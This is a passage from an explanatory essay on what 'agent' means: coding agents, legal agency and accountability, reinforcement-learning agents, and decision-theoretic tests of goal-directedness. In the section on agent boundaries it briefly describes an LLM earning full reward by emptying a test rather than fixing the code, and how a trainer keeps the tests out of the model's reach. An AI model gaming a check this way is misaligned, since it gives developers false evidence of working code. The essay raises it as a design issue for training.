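Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard the interview. In a post with the same title as the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) replied that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent". He agreed that agents that keep learning and can replace people would not arrive in 2025, but said coding agents that are very good at running tools in a loop were already here.

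The two claims are compatible once their definitions are written out. A system that repairs a failing test today is an agent by Willison's definition. To meet Karpathy's standard, it would also have to remember next month that this team never changes a test without asking, even if someone mentioned it only once.

The disagreement was also about how well the systems worked. In the same interview, Karpathy called Claude and Codex "very early agents" and "extremely impressive", and said he used them every day, but he thought they did not yet work well enough to be the employees that AI companies had in mind. He had found them unhelpful on nanochat, a project of his own, where they kept misreading his unusual code as if it followed common patterns from the internet.

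Karpathy's remark could easily mislead people who had not heard the definition. Fortune (2025) quoted "They just don't work" in an article about workers who fear for their jobs, where comparing agents to employees makes sense. But a reader who took "agents" to mean tool loops would have concluded that programs Karpathy used daily did not work.

Some of what Karpathy found missing may have arrived sooner than he expected. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes a later interview in which Karpathy worries, as the employer of a good team might, that he is becoming the bottleneck, because he has to work out what is worth building and how to direct "my agents". OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that its agents for companies have memory, accept corrections in conversation and improve as teams use them. That is close to the learning Karpathy wanted, but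 it is a vendor's claim without measurements, and a system that saves notes may still fall well short of an intern who learns the job.

### Who answers for a delegate's acts

In law, an employee who acts for a company is its agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of US agency law, describes agency as a relationship in which two persons, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

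Suppose a company tells its buyer, Ana, to order laptops for at most $1,000 each. If she orders some at $900, she has actual authority, and the contract is between the company and the supplier. If she orders some at $1,400 from a supplier who knows her as the company's buyer and doesn't know about the limit, the contract probably still binds the company. Lawyers call this apparent authority, because the company's own conduct led the supplier to believe she could place the order. But Ana has broken her duty to the company, which can try to recover its loss from her. She also owes it loyalty, so she may not secretly take a commission from the supplier.

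Suppose the company gives Ana's job to an LLM agent that can log in to the company's account with the supplier. An order at $1,400 may well bind the company as before. But the company cannot recover anything from the software, which owns nothing and never agreed to any duty. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an LLM agent is not an agent in this strict sense.

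US law nevertheless has the term "electronic agent", which predates LLMs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines it as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human saw its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) adds that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

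This is a much lower standard than OpenAI's or Karpathy's. A script that orders paper whenever fewer than 20 boxes are left is an electronic agent, although it contains no LLM and makes no choices. But Operator arguably fell outside the definition whenever a user approved an order before it went through, because an individual had reviewed it. The official comments on the 1999 act describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also say that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition. A 2005 United Nations convention covers nearly the same kind of program but uses the term "automated message system", which has the advantage of not suggesting a principal.

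These laws settle whether a contract can be valid when nobody reviewed it, but they don't settle every dispute about what the software promised. OpenAI's beginners' course advises a car company to prevent its model from offering customers a car for $1 and calling the offer contractually binding. A court might refuse to enforce that offer, since no sensible buyer would believe the company meant it. An unauthorised 10% discount would be a harder case, because a sensible buyer could believe it.

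Economists use "agent" more broadly than lawyers do. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling describe agency as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. The agent need not have any power to make contracts for the principal. What interests economists is that the agent may have other interests and that the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting cost into three parts:

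agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to check and control the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example by giving a guarantee. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not the best ones for the principal.

Software may have no interests of its own, but its mistakes cause similar losses. If a task would take a developer four hours, but checking a delegate's work takes one hour and overlooked mistakes take up another hour and a half on average, delegation saves an hour and a half. If the developer has to watch the delegate for all four hours, delegation saves no time. Confirmations and supervision make a system like Operator safer, but they also use up some of the time it saves.

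### Capability and authority

OpenAI's phrase "independently on behalf of the user" combines two properties that Richard Whitt separated, "agenticity" (the ability to act with little supervision) and "agentiality" (the authority to represent the user). A standing order at a bank has almost no agenticity, but it pays the rent with the customer's full authority. ChatGPT agent had far more agenticity and could probably have navigated a bank's website, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers.

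A better model can raise a system's agenticity without changing its agentiality. An administrator can also change a system's authority in a minute by editing its permissions, without changing the model or the code.

It may also be unclear whom the program represents. OpenAI describes a workspace agent that checks employees' software requests against the company's policies and list of approved tools. Employees submit the requests, but the agent works for the company, as a member of the purchasing department would. An employee who calls it "my agent" is mistaken about its principal. A shopping assistant that earns a commission from sellers raises a similar doubt. Its user may have authorised every purchase, but Ana would lose her job if she took commissions from sellers.

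### Accountability

Willison objects to defining agents as replacements for staff, which he calls his least favourite definition. He argues that people can take responsibility for their actions and learn from their mistakes, whereas putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan would make no sense. He quotes a 1979 IBM training slide, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

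The usual reply is that responsibility can stay with whoever deploys the software. The law already works this way in some cases. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a traveller he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the traveller. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent, and by most builders' definitions a chatbot that only answers questions is not one.

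*Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, takes the same approach and proposes baseline responsibilities for each party in an agentic system's life cycle. When a company uses a workspace agent, for example, OpenAI supplies the model, one employee builds the agent, an administrator decides which tools it can use, and another employee gives it the task. If the agent sends a customer's data to the wrong address, the customer can complain to the company, but the company still has to work out which of these parties should have prevented it.

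The reply refutes the slide's conclusion, since a computer can make a decision for which a person is accountable. It answers Willison's point about staff less well. Knowing she could lose her job affects what Ana does before she places an order, but a penalty for the company affects its software only if somebody changes the software or restricts its permissions. The accountable person also needs enough time to check the work. If a manager can review 20 orders a day and her delegate places 500, she is accountable for 480 she has not seen.

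## Agent as the part that chooses actions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of AI that studies software that learns from rewards and penalties. An RL program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score, without anybody editing its code. RL researchers call the part that acts and learns the "agent". This meaning is older than LLMs and does not involve a principal or a language model.

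The field's best-known textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent as "the learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside it. Engineers already used the terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal". Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they preferred "agent", "environment" and "action" because these words mean something to a wider audience.

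### States, actions and rewards

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions *A*, from which the agent chooses;
- transition probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward, the number that the agent receives after each action;
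- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The only two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose a search on a low battery yields two cans if the battery lasts, which it does 60% of the time. The expected reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. Recharging also earns nothing at first, but it makes the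 next search safe, so it is the better choice.

"Recharge when low, otherwise search" is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(*a* | *s*). To compare policies, RL researchers add up the rewards that follow time *t* into a single number, the return:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps from now counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the agent aims to maximize the expected return.

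If the robot's battery gauge is faulty, its reading doesn't reliably show which state the robot is in. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ that may reveal only part of the state *s*ₜ, so its policy generally has to choose actions based on the history *h*ₜ of observations and actions so far.

RL defines what passes between an agent and its environment much more precisely than it defines what an agent is. The five parts of an MDP don't include an agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that RL researchers can easily name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but have no such model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one example of what an agent might run on. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning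 under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) makes the same complaint and looks to evolution and theories of the origin of life for the missing account.

The textbook's first chapter, *Introduction*, informally lists four elements of an RL system: a policy, a reward signal, a value function (a prediction of the return from each state) and, optionally, a model of the environment. The policy is only one of these elements, but it is the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton gave a similar list for the agent itself: a policy, a value function, perception and a model of how the world responds to actions. This list omits reward, which comes from outside the agent.

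### Four tool calls as a decision process

We can treat fixing the failing test as a small decision process. Suppose the LLM makes four tool calls, and its trainer gives it a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end.

| Step | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | An error message that names `prices.py` | 0 |
| 2 | Read `prices.py` | The contents of the file | 0 |
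| 3 | Edit one line | Confirmation of the edit | 0 |
| 4 | Run the tests | All tests pass | 1 |

Here each tool call is one action. The state is everything on the machine that affects what happens next, including files the LLM has not opened, so the process is only partially observed. Most transition probabilities are 0 or 1, because an edit changes the file exactly as written, but a test that depends on a slow network might pass only nine times in ten. The return from the start is 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + γ³·1 = γ³, or 0.729 if γ = 0.9. A run that first read two irrelevant files would have a return of γ⁵, about 0.59, so discounting favours the shorter repair.

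We can also describe the same run one token at a time. Tokens are the words and word fragments that an LLM produces. If the four calls are 12, 18, 60 and 10 tokens long, the agent takes 100 actions, each chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Each action adds one token to the text, and 96 of them do nothing else. The other four each complete a tool call, and the harness then runs the tool and adds its output, which the LLM did not write. The reward is 0 for the first 99 tokens and 1 for the last.

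With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is now 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, though the LLM has done the same work. The trainer would have to raise γ to about 0.997 to get back to 0.729. With γ = 1, both descriptions give a return of 1, but then a long repair counts as much as a short one.

The two descriptions agree about behaviour. If a tool call consists of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

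π(call | *h*) = π(*x*₁ | *h*) × π(*x*₂ | *h*, *x*₁) × … × π(*x*ₙ | *h*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

If each token in a ten-token call has a probability of 0.99, the whole call therefore has a probability of about 0.90. But the agent made 4 decisions if we count tool calls and 100 if we count tokens, and both counts are correct. When builders say that an LLM decides the next step, they are counting tool calls.

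Learning works in much the same way for either unit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), includes REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods that adjust a policy directly. Suppose the trainer runs the repair task eight times and the tests pass twice. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, from each run's reward leaves 0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. The method then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actions in the successful runs become more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. It does not work out which actions led to the success, so if a successful run included a pointless look at an unrelated file, that becomes more likely too, at least until more runs correct it.

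Zhang and colleagues use both units at once. An LLM's actions include ordinary text, which it produces token by token, and tool calls, each of which may stand for a series of smaller actions. They say that text actions leave the environment unchanged. This is true if the environment is the file system, but not if it includes the network's input. If the LLM writes "the error is probably in the rounding", that sentence is part of the network's next input and may well affect what it does.

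### Drawing the boundary

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary between the two therefore usually lies inside the robot's or person's body, with a robot's motors and sensors and a person's muscles belonging to the environment. The agent may still know a great deal about its environment, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, "not of its knowledge".

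For an LLM that repairs tests, there are two obvious places to draw it.

| | Boundary around the weights alone | Boundary around model and harness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Tokens | Commands and edits that reach the machine |
| Observations | All the text that the harness supplies | The user's request and the output of the tools |
| System prompt | In the environment | In the agent |
| Record of earlier steps | In the environment | In the agent |
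| Limit of 50 rounds | In the environment | In the agent |
| Files and tests | In the environment | In the environment |
| Reward | In the environment | In the environment |

If the agent is only the weights, the harness is part of its environment, and the limit of 50 rounds is an external constraint, like the clock in a chess game. If the agent also includes the harness, the limit is part of how the agent itself works. Even the first boundary is less clear than it looks, because the network only produces a probability for each possible token. A few lines of code outside the weights then pick one at random, so an agent consisting strictly of weights would output probabilities rather than tokens.

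The choice of boundary can change what the agent should do. Suppose the harness shortens long error messages and cuts off the line that names `prices.py`. If the boundary is around the weights, the shortening makes the environment harder, and the best policy may be to run one test at a time so that the messages stay short. If the boundary is around both model and harness, the shortening is a flaw in the agent, which would do better to stop cutting the messages. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that basic quantities such as the best policy can change with the choice.

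Sutton and Barto's rule seems to favour the narrower boundary, because an LLM normally cannot rewrite its harness. But taken literally, the rule also puts the weights outside the agent, since the LLM cannot rewrite those. This problem doesn't arise in the textbook, where the agent includes a learning rule that changes the weights. Once training ends, the LLM freely determines only its next output.

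The rule also suggests how to stop the LLM from earning full marks by emptying a test. Sutton and Barto say the agent must not be able to arbitrarily change how the reward is calculated, because that calculation defines the task. Since the LLM can edit files, the trainer would have to calculate the reward from a separate copy of the tests that the tools can't reach.

Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places. They suggest that a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. One robot may contain several agents, and one agent's decisions can be part of the situation another faces. An agent can also be a small component of a robot, such as one that monitors the battery and sends commands to the control system. The rest of the robot is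 then part of its environment. In practice, researchers set the boundary when they choose which states, actions and rewards to study.

Sutton himself has drawn the boundary between agent and environment in different places. The textbook assumes that some preprocessing system produces the agent's description of its situation, and assigns that system "nominally" to the environment. In the 2025 interview, he counted producing this description, which he called perception, as one of the agent's four parts. In an LLM system, the harness does much of this work when it assembles the text the network reads. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains more control over its environment. This would happen, for example, if a developer gave the LLM a tool for editing its own system prompt.

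None of this causes RL researchers much trouble, because a paper normally specifies its states, actions and rewards. Confusion arises when people use the word "agent" in conversations where nobody specifies them.

### When the weights stop changing

An RL agent in the textbook sense usually includes its learning rule. In simplified form, the rule for REINFORCE is

θ ← θ + α(*G* − *b*)∇log π(run)

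Here θ stands for the weights, α for the size of the adjustment, *G* for the run's return and *b* for the average return. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the run more likely. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes an RL agent as one that observes the state, receives rewards and must use them to decide what to do.

A deployed LLM agent often has only the policy. When the developer's tests pass, the harness stops, but the network receives no reward and its parameters θ don't change. If the same test fails in the same way the next morning and nothing was saved from the day before, the LLM will choose its first tool call with the same probabilities as before. So an engineer can say that the agent fixed the test, while an RL researcher sees an unchanging policy and questions whether it is an agent.

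Yet RL researchers also use "agent" for programs that have stopped learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan describe the usual view of backgammon and Go, in which the agent plays a vast number of games until it plays well enough and can stop learning. They want the field to pay more attention to agents that keep improving, but they still apply the word to those that stop.

When a Go program's training ends, its play does not immediately change. It still carries out any search through possible moves, since a policy can include such a search. If an agent must learn, the program has nevertheless stopped being an agent, which seems strange. The end of learning does matter later, because an opponent who finds a trick that beats the program can keep using it.

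Sutton and Barto's textbook accepts evolutionary methods as a way to solve RL problems. These methods try out many static policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat the process. No policy learns during its own lifetime, but it can inherit a skill, as an animal can. Sutton and Barto set these methods aside because they are interested in systems that learn while interacting with their environment.

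Some theorists leave learning out of the definition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a goal-conditioned policy, written π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; ψ), which maps a history *h*ₜ and a goal ψ to the next action. An optimal agent maximizes the probability of achieving each goal, and a bounded agent may fail more often, up to a stated limit. The definition requires competence at a range of goals, but no reward and no learning rule. It suits a deployed LLM rather well, with "fix the failing test" as ψ and the record of the run as *h*ₜ, although the paper assumes for simplicity that the agent can observe its whole environment.

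### Sutton's stricter view

Sutton has objected to LLMs over both learning and goals. In the 2025 interview, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that a system without one is "just a behaving system". Patel suggested that LLMs do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a substantive goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens. He also argued that an LLM in conversation gets no feedback about what it should have said. In RL, the right action is whichever one brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs against what happens.

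He made the other objection in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When the interviewer asked whether LLM assistants learn from experience, since they store memories about her and learn from their context, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual. His reason is what he and Javed, his former student and co-founder, call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance, so it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it meets. For example, an LLM that repairs tests will sooner or later work for a team whose code and customs were not in its training data.

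These remarks are about intelligence and learning, and Sutton doesn't say in either conversation that a deployed LLM agent is not an agent. But his textbook calls the agent "the learner and decision maker", and a system with frozen weights and no reward is only a decision maker.

His point about goals seems weaker when a trainer has used RL on the LLM. Patel raised the case of models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that in mathematics they can have the goal of finding a proof, and that somebody has in some way given it to them. He thought the physical world was different, because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there. Repairing a test falls somewhere in between. The tests give a clear verdict, much as a proof checker does, but the LLM still has to find out what the files contain and how the team works. (Whether training by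 reward gives a network goals of its own is a further question.)

Javed said that extra context changes a model's state, but that the model does not learn from it. Deployed weights are often frozen, but he named two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models of the programming tool Cursor. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the weights in one batch. Javed counted this as continual learning but found it inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everybody else.

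People could reasonably disagree with Javed about whether an LLM's use of context counts as learning. Suppose the LLM sees an error message, edits line 12, runs the tests and gets the identical message. This time it opens another file. If the policy is a function of the latest message, the same input has produced a different action, so the policy has changed in response to experience, which looks like learning. If the policy is a function of the whole history, the input was longer the second time and the policy has not changed. Both views are mathematically valid, and Sutton and Javed take the second.

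Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They start from four conditions that an agent has to meet: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice made by the observer, which they call a reference frame. For example, a policy that maps each state to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a different response to the same input does. Goals also depend on the frame. An observer might try to infer a reward from the behaviour of a frozen system that receives none, but a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs some other principle to rule it out.

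Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave the formal proof for later. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong, because the purpose determines which frame to use. Someone should count changes within a run to learn whether an LLM can recover from a failed edit, but between runs to learn whether it will repeat yesterday's mistake. Once the frame is fixed, the question of whether the LLM adapts has a straightforward answer.

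### Agentic reinforcement learning

Researchers who train LLMs to use tools can answer part of Sutton's criticism. He told Patel that LLMs learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, whereas a system that learns from experience tries things and sees what works. Learning from examples describes the first stage of training well, but in the second stage an LLM can now practise on tasks like the failing test, where it makes its own tool calls, sees their actual results and receives a reward at the end.

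In a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang and colleagues call this agentic reinforcement learning. They contrast it with the earlier practice of training LLMs on human preferences, in which the state is a single prompt, the action is the complete response, and the episode ends after one step with one score. In the agentic version, the LLM acts many times in a partially observed environment. It gets a reward for completing the task and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. One of their examples is a reward for passing a unit test.

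The contrast between one step and many holds only if a whole response counts as one action. If each token counts as an action, a 300-word answer already takes hundreds of steps. Agentic RL adds an environment that can respond between those steps. When writing an ordinary answer, the LLM only adds tokens to the text, but a tool call might return an unexpected error message.

The LLM learns from its own current behaviour in such training. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, adds a second training objective to the usual one and computes both from runs of the current policy. The method reassesses the limits of the model's knowledge at every training step, because they may change as the model improves. This training meets the demand for trial, error and reward while it lasts, but Sutton could accept everything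 in the survey and still object that learning stops when the model is released.

Zhang and colleagues call the LLM both a "learnable policy" and an agent, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rejects this usage: "A policy is not an agent." It defines the policy as the behaviour and the agent as the full system that acts, meaning the model together with its harness. The distinction is sensible for developers because the same weights can behave very differently with another prompt or set of tools.

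It fits less well with the glossary's account of the word's history, which describes an agent in RL as "simply a function that takes an observation and returns an action". Such a function is a policy, or at least a simple kind of policy, and the description leaves out the learner. Hugging Face assigns learning to a separate component, the trainer, which runs the agent many times, scores the results and updates the model's weights. Sutton and Barto put the learning inside the agent, so switching off the trainer would remove part of their agent but leave Hugging Face's complete and ready for use.

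Two works from October 2026 keep adaptation in the definition but don't require the weights to change. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback "to adapt their action policy". It also describes a growing role for learning while a model is in use. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that "a process has a program; an agent has a policy generator", meaning an agent produces its way of acting instead of following a fixed one. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it keeps context across conversations, pursues the user's objectives and changes its approach after feedback.

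Suppose a developer tells the test-repair system never to change a test without asking, and the harness saves this as a note and adds it to every later prompt. A month later, the system asks before changing a test. Its weights haven't changed, so by Sutton's standard it has learned nothing. If the agent includes both the model and the harness, its policy has changed because of something that happened to it, but if the agent is only the weights, its policy is the same and the note is a new part of its environment.

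## Agent as a system that pursues goals

In an RL problem, the reward comes from outside the agent. Decision theorists put the goal inside it. Their agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often mean this kind of agent, because a system that picks actions for their outcomes may reach those outcomes in ways its makers never considered.

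Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of 0. If the mouse knows all this, its two options compare as follows:

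EU(right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

EU(left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. But the calculation uses the mouse's beliefs, which may be wrong. A mouse that thought the cheese was probably on the left would be rational to go left, and would usually find no cheese. Somebody who only saw it go left couldn't tell whether it was mistaken about the cheese or didn't want any.

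Decision theorists don't require an agent, such as a mouse, to multiply probabilities when it chooses. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a system behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function if its choices between gambles meet four conditions. It must be able to rank any two options, and its rankings must not go in circles. A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a definite preference, and mixing the same third option into two gambles must not change which one the system prefers.

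### Why some utility function always fits

An old objection to defining an agent as a system that acts "as if" it maximizes utility is that every system fits the definition. For any system, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of what it did and 0 to every other history, and the system maximizes that function perfectly. This is true of an LLM that repairs the failing test, an LLM that deletes it, and a rock. Calling something a utility maximizer in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other system or help predict what it will do.

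Even circular preferences can be represented by a utility function if outcomes are described in enough detail. Suppose somebody picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utility function over the three fruits fits these choices, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself. But a utility function does fit if "an apple instead of a banana" and "an apple instead of a cherry" count as different outcomes. As Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar note in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), philosophers often argue for this reason that such representations are easy to construct.

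The objection succeeds only if the utility function can depend on anything, including the system's own movements. If the mouse's utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, then a mouse that can smell the cheese on the left but goes right is not maximizing its utility. This restriction has to be set before the mouse is observed, because an observer who can add preferences afterwards, such as one for going right, can explain any behavior.

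Another answer is to require the utility function to predict the system's choices. An observer fits the function to some of the choices and then checks it against the rest. The function that rewards one exact history fails because it doesn't predict the next choice. A related proposal, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to Orseau and colleagues, is that an agent's behaviour should have a shorter description with an objective than without one. Kenton and colleagues object that this can't work when there are only two possible behaviours, since each already has a very short description. They also object that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock may, by accident, be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and its behaviour is then optimal for stopping the water.

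### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, which Wooldridge and Jennings used to exclude the light switch, centers on prediction. There are three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A physicist could calculate the currents in its circuits. An engineer could work out what the program is designed to do in this position. Anyone who plays chess could assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then look for a good move. This third method, called the intentional stance, requires no knowledge of how the program works and is the only practical one for most opponents of a strong program.

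Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well, and that nothing further needs to be true of its internal workings. This makes it easier to study whether a system has goals, since observers can measure how accurate the predictions are. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on this idea.

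Their example also uses a mouse, but there is no ice, and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of one half, so the average logarithm of that probability is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Another observer assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes, and that the probability of each move *d* is proportional to exp(β × EU(*d*)), where β sets how reliably the mouse does what is best for it. The best-fitting β gives an 80% chance of walking towards the cheese, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

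The score is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and for any outcome that a system's actions cannot affect, as one would want. An LLM whose output nobody runs is therefore not goal-directed towards passing tests, however good its suggested corrections are. The score also has some odd properties. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 too, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Comparing scores from different tasks also means little, because the maximum grows with the size of the task. Fifty choices between two moves, for example, allow a score of about 34.7.

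When a system's possible goals are unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behavior, but someone still has to choose the class. If it included functions of the mouse's own movements, any mouse with completely fixed habits would get the maximum score, and the earlier objection would apply again.

### Would the system act differently?

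Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example with the ice, suppose somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will now go left. It will also go left if the cheese isn't moved but the ice gets so bad that the mouse lands on the wrong side 75% of the time. If both things change, it should go right again, with the same expected utility as before, 0.70. A mouse that adjusts correctly to all of these changes is very unlikely to be reaching the cheese by accident.

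The same kind of experiment can distinguish a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. If someone makes sure the mouse gets the cheese regardless of where it stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat alone fails the test because it wouldn't behave differently if its actions had different effects. If an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a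 different policy, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

Kenton and colleagues don't test an LLM agent, and the thermostat may be the wrong comparison for one. Suppose a repository contains two copies of a program and a note saying that the tests use the second copy. An LLM reads the note and edits the second copy. The developer then switches the tests to the first copy and corrects the note. If the LLM now edits the first copy, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, although its weights are the same. One could reply, as Sutton and Javed do about learning, that only the policy's input has changed. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell them in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed, so it would be strange not to count an LLM that adapts in the same way.

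This one success would be weak evidence, since the LLM may have learned just to edit whichever file a note mentions. In a harder version, the note is left uncorrected, so the LLM edits the wrong copy, runs the tests and gets the same error. If it then finds out which file the tests load, it is responding to the consequences of its edits, but if it keeps editing the wrong file, it is behaving like the thermostat. A given LLM may well pass with some changes and fail with others, so the causal test is unlikely to give a single answer for LLM agents in general.

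The formal version of the test also depends on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents if, among other things, every agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which no LLM does. Someone also has to choose the model's variables, and that choice can affect whether a given variable counts as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test gives only a yes or a no. The procedure also counts a person and a robot assistant as a single agent when they share one utility function, which is a problem for cases like a developer and an LLM that both want the code to pass its tests.

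### Turner's case for saying "policy"

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in an online essay that people should stop calling networks trained with reinforcement learning "agents". He believes that most of the risk of extinction from AI comes from agentic systems, so he wants to know which kinds of training produce them. He argues that calling every trained network an agent assumes the answer, like a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal" during the investigation. The term "policy" avoids this problem because it is accurate for any rule that turns observations into actions and implies nothing about how the network works.

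Turner would call a network agentic if it planned internally towards a goal that it represents. In his example, a network looks three steps ahead and picks the action that it predicts will yield the most diamonds. This is a much stricter standard than Dennett's. A network that had simply memorised good moves could be easy to predict from the intentional stance, but Turner would still call it a policy.

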